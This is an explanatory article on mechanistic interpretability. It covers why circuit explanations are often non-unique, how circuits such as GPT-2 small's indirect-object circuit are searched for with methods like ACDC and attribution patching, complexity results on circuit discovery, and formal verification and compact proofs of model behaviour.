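The S reading and the version with P and Q swapped have the same gates, so they tie on any measure of length. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that this problem occurs in an even smaller system. An input X is copied to two nodes, A and B, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A always gives the right output, and so does one containing only B. Because the system is symmetrical, any criterion that treats A and B alike leaves the two circuits tied.

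Choosing the simplest circuit would also give the wrong answer here, because the system uses both nodes. Interventions can show this. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The corresponding test on B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves only the larger circuit with both nodes.

### Stricter tests and looser mappings

That example supports another reply, which is to make the causal tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues note that IIA does not fully implement the theory of causal abstraction that inspired it. The theory requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving anything out.

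How much a causal test can establish depends on the mappings it allows. Researchers have usually looked for an algorithm's variables in individual neurons or in weighted sums of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs it, given four further assumptions:

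- the possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.

The proof works because each layer still contains all the information about the input. A flexible enough mapping can use that information to compute the algorithm's steps itself, then set activations that make the rest of the network produce the required output, so the algorithm may be in the mapping rather than the network.

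Sutter and colleagues describe the mapping in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect knowledge of the network and its inputs. But they also trained flexible mappings on a limited set of examples and tested them on new ones. On a name-completion task like the one Chen's team used, these mappings reached an IIA of 100 percent in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Mappings built from weighted sums came close to 100 percent only after the model had finished training.

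Restricting mappings to weighted sums therefore makes the test informative again, but a restricted mapping would miss any features that the network stores in another way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. A high IIA is thus evidence for an algorithm only under an assumption about how the network stores information, and researchers have to test that assumption too.

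### Treating explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after this experiment, proposes treating explanations of networks as statistical estimates, with the same safeguards against false discoveries.

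Researchers would state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure mistakes. The score of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = average error of *e*'s answers, over the chosen questions.

*L* equals 1 − IIA if the questions are all the base–source swaps, weighted equally, and each wrong output counts as an error of 1. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest possible *L*. If several are tied, as with XOR, the proposal is to report all of them. Adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but cannot enlarge it.

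Under the proposal, researchers would also apply the same method to networks that cannot contain the mechanism, such as copies with random weights. In one test, simple classifiers predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. They did better than guessing at every layer, but they did not reliably beat classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Such checks can take little compute, since twenty randomised copies are enough to reach the conventional 5 percent threshold for significance and some kinds of randomisation take no more than one forward pass.

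Whether a set of neurons appears to matter can depend on what their activations are replaced with, as Yavuz found with 12 neurons in a small language model. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The first test alone would have suggested that the neurons helped to recall the capital, but the second gave no sign that they carried information about the particular question.

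In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, repeating the search on 100 resamples of their data. They also varied the prompts and settings. Small changes often produced very different circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling to show how stable each circuit is, which requires more computation, although researchers can reuse some stored results.

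These practices would stop a researcher from presenting one of 45,543 interpretations as the only one, but they would not reduce the number. That requires interventions for which the interpretations predict different results. With two nodes, the interventions to try were obvious. In a large network, a backup route may matter only in some contexts, so nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it, and trying a wide range of them could require an impractical amount of data.

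## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small: the cost of searching for circuits

A computer could go through every part of the XOR network, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Researchers therefore have to search language models selectively. They have tried many search methods on one circuit, which a team led by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found by hand in 2022. The circuit performs the name-completion task that Chen and colleagues also used, in which the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

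### The circuit found by hand

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured the model's lead, which is its score for the right name minus its score for the other name. The lead averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 percent of them. The success rate depends on the setup, and was only 79.7 percent in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

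The proposed algorithm is to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To find the heads responsible, the team used a technique called path patching, which replaces what one head sends directly to a chosen later part of the network while keeping every other head's output fixed. They first identified the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on, and ended up with 26 heads in seven groups.

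| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
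| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if a researcher disables the name movers |

The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) send information about both the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with different names or a different order. Let *P* be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Let *N* be 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it is reversed. The results roughly fitted

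lead = 2.31*P* + 0.99*N*,

so position mattered more than the name itself.

The circuit on its own achieved 87 percent of the full model's lead. The team also tested whether the circuit and the full model still behaved alike after losing the same heads, because a difference would reveal parts they had missed. There are 67 million ways to remove some of 26 heads, so they could test only a sample. The circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the two leads differ by as much as 3.09. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and the team had no explanation for them.

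They also didn't know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the neurons contribute. Removing any one layer of neurons after the first did little harm, but removing all of those layers made the model unable to do the task.

The explanation did help the team design sentences that the model more often gets wrong. The circuit relies on one name being repeated, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

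### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues wrote an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to do the patching. It treats heads and layers of neurons as components and removes connections between them.

1. A researcher supplies prompts, contrasting prompts and a threshold, τ.
2. ACDC starts at the output with the whole network intact.
3. It picks one connection into the current component, replaces the value that the connection carries with the value from the contrasting prompt, and runs the network.
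4. If the output has changed by less than τ, it removes the connection permanently. Otherwise it puts the connection back.
5. After testing every connection into that component, it moves to the one before, until it reaches the input.

ACDC usually measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *D*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It removes a connection if

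*D*(full network, circuit without the connection) − *D*(full network, current circuit) < τ.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current circuit's divergence is 0.10. ACDC removes a connection if doing so raises the divergence to 0.12, but keeps it if removal would raise the divergence to 0.30. Each decision depends on what ACDC has already removed, so the order of the tests can affect the result, as it did in one of the team's experiments.

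### Counting the passes

The number of tests depends on the number of connections. A head has three inputs: queries and keys, which together determine where it attends, and values, which determine what it copies. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 12 heads and one block of neurons, which gives the layer 12 × 3 + 1 = 37 inputs and 13 outputs. Each output feeds every later layer, and the starting list feeds every layer. This gives the following count of connections.

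- The numbers of earlier outputs available to the 12 layers are 1, 14, 27 and so on up to 144, which add up to 870. With 37 inputs per layer, this gives 32,190 connections.
- Each block of neurons also receives the outputs of the 12 heads in its own layer, which adds 144.
- The final output receives everything, which adds 157.

The total is 32,491. (Conmy and colleagues counted 32,923 under a slightly different convention.) For *L* layers with *H* heads each, the formula is

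connections = (3*H* + 1)(*L* + (*H* + 1)*L*(*L* − 1)/2) + *HL* + (*H* + 1)*L* + 1.

Conmy's team used 50 prompts for this task. Testing every connection on each prompt would take about 1.6 million forward passes. ACDC can get by with fewer passes because it can skip the connections into any component that no longer feeds anything. In a simplified version with one input per head, the search took 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Some larger experiments took several hours.

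Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with the kind of linear estimate used on the "Nobel Peace" network. For each connection,

estimated change in metric = (contrast value − normal value) × slope,

where the slope is the change in the metric per unit of change in the value. (A connection carries a list of numbers, so the full formula adds up this product over the list.) Researchers then keep the connections with the largest estimates. At two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, 50 pairs take 100 forward and 50 backward passes.

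The difference grows with model size. The last row of the following table gives the dimensions of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 32,491 |
| Twice the layers | 24 | 12 | 134,245 |
| Twice the heads | 12 | 24 | 121,915 |
| Twice both | 24 | 24 | 506,629 |
| Chinchilla | 80 | 64 | 39.7 million |

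ACDC tests each connection once, so the number of tests grows roughly quadratically with the number of components, although Syed and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. Chinchilla has about 1,200 times as many connections as GPT-2 small, and each pass takes about 600 times as much arithmetic. A search that takes 8 minutes on GPT-2 small would therefore take roughly a decade on the same chip, even if Chinchilla fitted on it. Attribution patching would still need only 150 passes, although each would take more arithmetic than on GPT-2 small.

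Smaller units increase the count much further. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer and 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculated that Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron separately at each token. Patching one per second would take about 85 years.

### Errors in the fast estimates

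Attribution patching is often inaccurate for individual connections. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues' estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the effects they measured by patching. Still, attribution patching agreed with circuits researchers had identified by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A rough ranking can be enough to separate important connections from the rest, so the team suggested using attribution patching first and then running ACDC on the connections that remain.

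Kramár and colleagues identified two ways the estimate can miss an important component. One occurs when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one word. A slight change to its query then makes almost no difference, so the slope is close to zero, even though replacing the whole query might redirect the head to another word. Recalculating the attention directly fixes this and takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

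The other problem arises when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score directly but causes a later head to subtract 9. The true effect is 1, but if the method overestimates the subtraction as 10, the head appears to do nothing. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the slopes through a different layer each time. This would take 12 extra backward passes for GPT-2 small and 80 for Chinchilla. They then patch the highest-ranked components to check them and patch random groups of the others to estimate how large any missed effect could be.

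Researchers are still working to make these estimates more accurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction that accounts for how the slope changes.

### What ACDC recovered and missed

With a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads for the indirect-object task. All nine belonged to the 26-head circuit and they were enough to do the task, but they did not include the negative name movers. At a lower threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 connections and found the negative name movers, along with several heads that Wang's team had not reported.

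When Conmy and colleagues used the lead as the metric instead of KL divergence, ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold. Removing a head that lowers the right name's score increases the lead, so ACDC discards that head when searching for a large lead. Some circuits they found this way had a lead of over 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts.

The results also depended on whether ACDC replaced values with those from contrasting prompts or with zeros. Conmy and colleagues scored each combination by how well it separated connections in the known circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

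| Task | KL divergence, contrast values | KL divergence, zeros | Task's own metric, contrast values | Task's own metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Reversing a list | Not tested | Not tested | 0.20 | 1.00 |

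Contrast values worked better for the indirect-object task, but only zeros worked for reversing a list. Researchers can discover which values work when they already know the circuit, but for a new behaviour they may have to run several versions of the search and decide which result to believe. Attribution patching cannot use KL divergence in the ordinary way, because the divergence is at its minimum when the network is intact, so every slope there is zero.

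The scores also depend on the known circuits being correct. That assumption is safe for the list-reversing network, which researchers compiled from a program, but Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary connections and lack some important ones. For the Python task, ACDC found a head that was missing from the original hand-made circuit, and the circuit's discoverers later added it.

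### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested the manual approach on Chinchilla. It examined how the model finds the letter (A, B, C or D) of the right answer in a multiple-choice test, but not how it knows which answer is right. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 26 percent when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while Chinchilla scored 68 percent. The researchers therefore could not have studied this behaviour in the smaller model.

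Locating the last part of the circuit was fairly easy. Because the residual stream is a sum, one forward pass per prompt is enough to measure how much each of the 5,120 heads and 80 blocks of neurons adds directly to the score for the right letter. 45 of these components accounted for 80 percent of the positive contributions, so the team had to patch only those. Patching them together reproduced most of the model's performance. Plots of where the heads attend were also still useful in a model this large.

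Explaining the components was harder. The most interesting heads attend to the correct letter and raise its score. The team suspected that these heads use a general feature for an item's place in a list, such as "second item", and compressed the information that guides their attention into three dimensions. The compressed version worked well for A, B, C and D, but with random letters such as O, E, B and P it recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The heads seem to use both an item's place in the list and something specific to the usual letters.

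The team wrote pseudocode for these heads but considered it only a first approximation. Its variable "item number" implies that the labels themselves do not matter, which was only partly true. A more accurate description would have had to return to the underlying algebra. The team also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched. Most of the circuit's earlier parts remained undiscovered, and Lieberum and colleagues called the work labour-intensive.

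### Newer search methods

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) used optimisation to decide which connections to remove. Applying this method to CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, required 32 H100s, which are more powerful chips than the A100.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* avoids interventions altogether. Its method, CircuitLasso, records activations on many inputs and tries to predict later activations from earlier ones using as few connections as possible. If *X* holds the activations and *A* the strengths of the connections, it minimises

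‖*X* − *A*ᵀ*X*‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in *A*),

where a larger λ leaves fewer connections. The main test used 16 artificial networks with known circuits, plus an indirect-object case. The comparison included a refined version of attribution patching, EAP-IG, which takes slopes at several points between the normal and contrast values.

| Method | Average number of wrong or missing connections | Average time |
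|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| Basic attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG in a third of the time. But because it uses only observations of the network, the connections it finds can reflect correlation rather than influence. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", which the paper attributes to a coincidence in the data. A researcher would still have to intervene on the network to find out which connections matter.

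*MechRL* addresses the need to start a new search for each behaviour. Its trained agent first uses EAP-IG to narrow GPT-2 small's connections to 3,000, then removes many of them at a time. In the results below for the indirect-object task, faithfulness is based on KL divergence, and one pass covers a whole batch of prompts.

| Method | Connections kept | Faithfulness | Forward passes for the search |
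|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 211 | 90% | 11,918 |
| EAP-IG | 1,000 | 91% | None after the initial scoring |
| MechRL's agent | 1,123 | 96% | 2,528 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of ten behaviours. EAP-IG needed by far the least computation, but for some behaviours it could not reach 90 percent faithfulness even with 3,000 connections.

Training MechRL's agent took about 600,000 passes. Across the ten behaviours, ACDC averaged about 8,300 passes per search and the trained agent about 2,500, so the agent would have to search for roughly 100 circuits to make up for its training. This estimate assumes no further training, but the version that did best on new behaviours had about 40,000 extra training passes for each one, more than ACDC used in any of its searches.

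### The interpretation that remains

All of these methods return a list of components or connections. *MechRL* explicitly automates only the search, and CircuitLasso's timings for language-model features exclude the time people spent interpreting the features. On Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, CircuitLasso selected 59 features in 107 seconds, compared with 908 seconds for a method based on interventions. Someone then had to read the features and decide which ones encoded a person's gender.

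Faster searches therefore make interpretation a larger share of the work. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports that circuits in large models can still have hundreds of connections and that interpreting them fully remains difficult. Wang and colleagues had to design separate experiments to find out what each group of heads did, such as checking whether the name movers copy names in general. ACDC's list of 211 connections does not include that information. Language models might supply some of it, but the indirect-object circuit is now too well known to be a good test of whether they can. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit's main groups of heads by referring to the published work.

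## Proofs about the difficulty of finding circuits and checking explanations

None of the methods that researchers have tried on GPT-2 small is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit that does the task. Computational complexity theory can sometimes show that no fast method could guarantee this, because its results cover every possible algorithm for a problem.

### What makes a problem intractable

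Theorists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Trying every subset of *n* neurons takes 2ⁿ steps, a number that grows much faster. With 100 neurons, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, though many of these problems seem slow to solve. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The hardness results below depend on this assumption or on similar ones.

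An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if the running time grows explosively only with some quantity *k* that stays small in practice, such as the number of layers. Theorists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable. An algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × *n* steps needs about a million of them when *n* is 1,000 and *k* is 10, while one that takes *n*ᵏ steps needs 10³⁰. Researchers can also accept an approximate answer, such as a circuit slightly larger than the smallest.

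### Which circuit questions are hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) checked whether either workaround works for circuits. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which consist of layers of neurons without attention. Transformers contain such blocks, so the results are also relevant to searching for circuits of neurons in language models.

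They turned what researchers want to know into precise questions, and asked each one both for particular inputs and for every possible input.

| Question | Particular inputs | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Which small set of neurons gives the network's output on its own? | Hard | Harder still |
| Which small set changes the output if a researcher removes it or fixes its activations? | Hard | Hard |
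| Which small set brings about another input's output when patched in from that input? | Hard | Hard |
| Which small set overlaps every circuit that is sufficient on its own? | Hard | Hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | Hard | Hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any *k* neurons from a chosen group? | Hard, but tractable for a small group | Hard, but tractable for a small group and few input neurons |
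| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | Tractable | Open |
| Which circuit is sufficient and contains at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Tractable | Open |

Finding a circuit is harder when it has to match the network on every input, because even checking a proposed circuit may then be intractable. A researcher can check a circuit for one input by running the circuit and the network once each, but 100 binary inputs allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Researchers can also efficiently translate the search for a one-input circuit into satisfiability, a standard logic problem for which good solvers have been developed over decades. They cannot expect to do this when the circuit has to work on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often turn out not to be faithful elsewhere.

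Finding a small sufficient circuit stays hard even if the network's depth, its numbers of input and output neurons, its largest weights and biases, and the size of the circuit are all small at once. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, had earlier studied the related question of which input features are enough to determine a network's decision. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small sufficient set of features is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

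Approximating the smallest sufficient circuit is also hard. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses. Three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally give a wrong answer or run slowly also fail. These results do not by themselves exclude a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size. They also assume that the circuit must reproduce the output exactly, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate agreement for later work.

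### How a proof of hardness works

To prove that a problem is hard, theorists show that a fast solution to it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. One of Adolfi and colleagues' proofs starts from the clique problem, which is to find *k* people in a large group who all know each other. In outline, they turn the group into a network with four layers:

1. an input neuron, which is on;
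2. a neuron for each person, which the input switches on;
3. a neuron for each pair of acquaintances, which comes on only if the neurons for both people are on;
4. an output neuron, which comes on only if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 of the pair neurons are on.

The number *k*(*k* − 1)/2 is how many pairs there are among *k* people. As long as the whole group contains that many acquaintances, the full network's output is on. The question is then whether some circuit of at most

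2 + *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2

neurons also turns the output on. Such a circuit must include the input, the output and at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pair neurons, so it has room for at most *k* people. So few people can form that many pairs of acquaintances only if they all know each other. For *k* = 4, the limit is 12 neurons: the input, the output, six pairs and four people. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore find cliques quickly too.

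The construction has four layers however large the group is, so the problem is no easier for shallow networks. The size of the circuit depends only on *k*, so limiting the search to small circuits amounts to looking for small cliques, which theorists believe is not fixed-parameter tractable.

### What stays tractable

The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. Researchers can find one by binary search. They put the neurons in any order and remove the first half. If the output stays the same, they remove half of the rest, and if it changes, they put back half of what they just removed. They continue until they have two sets that differ by one neuron, one that preserves the output and one that doesn't. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests.

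The method identifies one neuron that the circuit needs, but the circuit might contain 900,000 others that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that Conmy's ACDC, which also removes components in a fixed order, is suited to finding circuits of this looser kind. They think this explains some of its successes and some of the superfluous components in the circuits it finds. They do not settle how hard it is to find a circuit from which no neuron can be removed when the circuit's size is not restricted.

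The tractable case of robustness is useful in practice. A researcher can check whether any combination of 20 suspected backup neurons matters for one output by trying every combination, which takes about a million runs.

### Worst cases and trained networks

A hardness result means that no fast algorithm succeeds on *every* network. It doesn't show whether the networks people train are among the difficult ones. The network built from a group of acquaintances has weights chosen to encode a puzzle, and training on text or photographs might rarely produce anything like it. Satisfiability is also NP-hard, yet modern solvers handle many large industrial problems because those problems have regularities that the worst cases lack.

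Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have helpful structure, such as redundancy, which would give a search more circuits to find. They think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing search methods give inconsistent and sometimes unfaithful results. That evidence is fairly weak, since search methods would also disagree if a network had many equally good circuits, as the XOR network did, and finding any one of them might then be easy. The proofs show that anyone who promises a fast and reliable method has to say what property of trained networks it relies on. They cover only the search for a circuit, not its interpretation.

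### Guarantees for a smaller claim

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, get guarantees by asking for less. Their circuits do not have to match the network on every input, or exactly. Around each of a batch of images, they define a small region that contains every slightly altered version of the image, and they require that

‖circuit's output − network's output‖ ≤ *δ*

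throughout these regions, where *δ* is a tolerance. A region contains infinitely many images, so testing samples cannot establish this. Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. They then run a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region.

Their search removes one part at a time and leaves it out if the verifier can still prove the bound. They compared it with the same search using sampled inputs, on image classifiers commonly used to test verifiers. The parts were neurons for handwritten digits and filters for the other tasks, where each filter detects one pattern across the whole image. The results below are averages over 100 batches, with one circuit per batch.

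| Images | Parts in circuit, sampled / verified | Sampled circuits that held throughout the regions | Time, sampled / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds / 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds / 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds / 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

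Most of the circuits that passed on samples failed on some barely altered image. The verified circuits all held throughout, and they needed at most a few more parts on average. But verification made the search roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times slower. Finding all 100 circuits for the everyday objects would take about 83 hours if the searches ran one after another.

Hadad and colleagues also verified circuits against a whole range of patching values instead of only zeros, which took 90 minutes per circuit for the everyday objects. They acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

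### Four meanings of "minimal"

They also use a small example to distinguish four grades of minimal circuit. Six parts receive the inputs A and B, and the network combines their outputs with XOR. Part 1 outputs B, parts 2 and 3 output A, parts 4 and 5 output "A XOR B", and part 6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs B.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is indispensable | Parts 1 to 5 |
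| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck on a circuit of parts 1, 2 and 3 even when part 1 works alone. Removing only part 2 or only part 3 breaks the circuit, so the search keeps both. Repeated passes over the remaining parts don't help, and can take up to about *n*² tests for *n* parts.

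This cannot happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity. The example lacks it, since part 1 works alone but parts 1 and 2 together do not. With monotonicity, a single pass of *n* tests is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it requires the circuit to work for every input in a region and every patching value from a region at least as large. Their proof also requires that activations of different parts can occur in any combination. This condition is demanding because later neurons in a real network depend on earlier ones, so many combinations never occur.

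The smallest circuit of all can be found using blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal breaks the network. If the test is monotonic, every working circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest circuit. Checking only blocking sets of up to three parts gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs, the circuit from the one-pass search was already at this limit, which proved that no smaller one existed. But a network with 1,000 parts has about 166 million sets of three, and each may need its own run of the verifier.

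### The cost of proving that a part is unnecessary

Claiming that a circuit is sufficient also means claiming that the network can do without everything outside it. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines how hard it is to prove that a system can do without some of its inputs, such as the sensors that feed a controller. Removing an internal neuron is somewhat different because a researcher must also choose a value to replace its activation, but the same imbalance between the two kinds of proof arises.

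You can prove that a sensor matters by finding two situations that differ only in that sensor's reading and call for different responses, but proving that it doesn't matter requires showing that no such pair exists. Simas proves that this is intractable in general, even for a single sensor and two possible actions, if the system is given as a compact circuit that computes its responses. A simplified version of the argument takes any logical formula and adds a switch. The system always accepts when the switch is off, but when it is on, the system accepts only if the formula is true. The switch is therefore unnecessary exactly when the formula is true for every setting of its variables, and checking that is a standard hard problem.

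In an experiment with a digit classifier, the number of image blocks needed to reproduce its predictions depended on which inputs the claim covered. The classifier divides each image into 16 blocks, each with one of four brightness levels. For 510 distinct test images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. For all 4.3 billion possible combinations, 15 were needed. Some of these combinations look nothing like handwriting, so whether the extra blocks matter depends on the images the classifier will be used on.

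Simas could settle the larger claim because the classifier was a decision tree, which sorts images by a series of simple comparisons. The tree had 121 end points, each covering a box of possible inputs, so comparing at most 7,260 pairs of boxes was enough to check all 4.3 billion combinations. Other kinds of structure, such as symmetry, can also keep the computation for these proofs small. Simas points out that his estimates of that computation leave out the work of discovering the structure, which for a neural network is the work of interpretability.

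### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reasoned that researchers who understand how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no neurons, and their average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

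Gross and colleagues examined one of them closely and found a simple explanation, which then held for the others. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last. Other routes through the network have little effect.

Each proof gives a minimum accuracy *b*, so that

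*b* ≤ actual accuracy over all possible inputs.

A proof must allow for the worst case wherever it leaves something unexplained. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate *b*.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Using the separate routes through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Using the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

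The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and uses no understanding of how it works. The second proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. For example, checking sequences such as (50, 12, 12, 30) and (50, 7, 7, 30) is enough to cover (50, 12, 7, 30). The third proof also uses the finding that attention rises steadily with size. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes that the head copies the most harmful of them.

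The second proof would save much more computation on longer sequences. With ten numbers instead of four, brute force would take about 170 billion times as much computation, but the second proof only about six times as much. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because brute force was not feasible for more.

Shorter proofs guaranteed less, because they replaced the network's calculations with simpler approximations. Some of the shortest guaranteed almost nothing. Less was lost when the explanation was more accurate. Several proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number, and among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks where this was closer to true. A proof can therefore be used to grade an explanation, and a vague or wrong one will score badly. Wu and colleagues later applied the same test to their account of group multiplication.

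The proofs ran on all 151 transformers, so the explanation did not have to be found again for each one. But devising the proofs took a lot of expertise. The team wrote 102 proof strategies for a task that a programmer can solve in one line, and still could not shorten the part of the proof that checks the copying.

### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small leftovers in the weights that follow no pattern anyone can describe. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 600 times stronger than the next strongest pattern, so ignoring everything else does little harm. But calculating the product is one of the computationally intensive steps that a short proof is supposed to avoid.

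The alternative is to simplify each matrix before multiplying and then bound the combined error. Each simplification introduces a small error, and unless it is known how the errors interact, the proof must allow for the case where they reinforce each other as much as possible. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

Suppose, for example, that a calculation has ten steps, each of which may be off by 10 percent. If every error pushes the result upwards, the result is too high by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If the errors are independent and as likely to go one way as the other, they largely cancel, and the result is typically off by about 32 percent. In a network the errors usually do seem to cancel, but a proof would have to show that they do, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why.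 Deeper networks have more steps, so the gap between the worst case and the typical case should widen.
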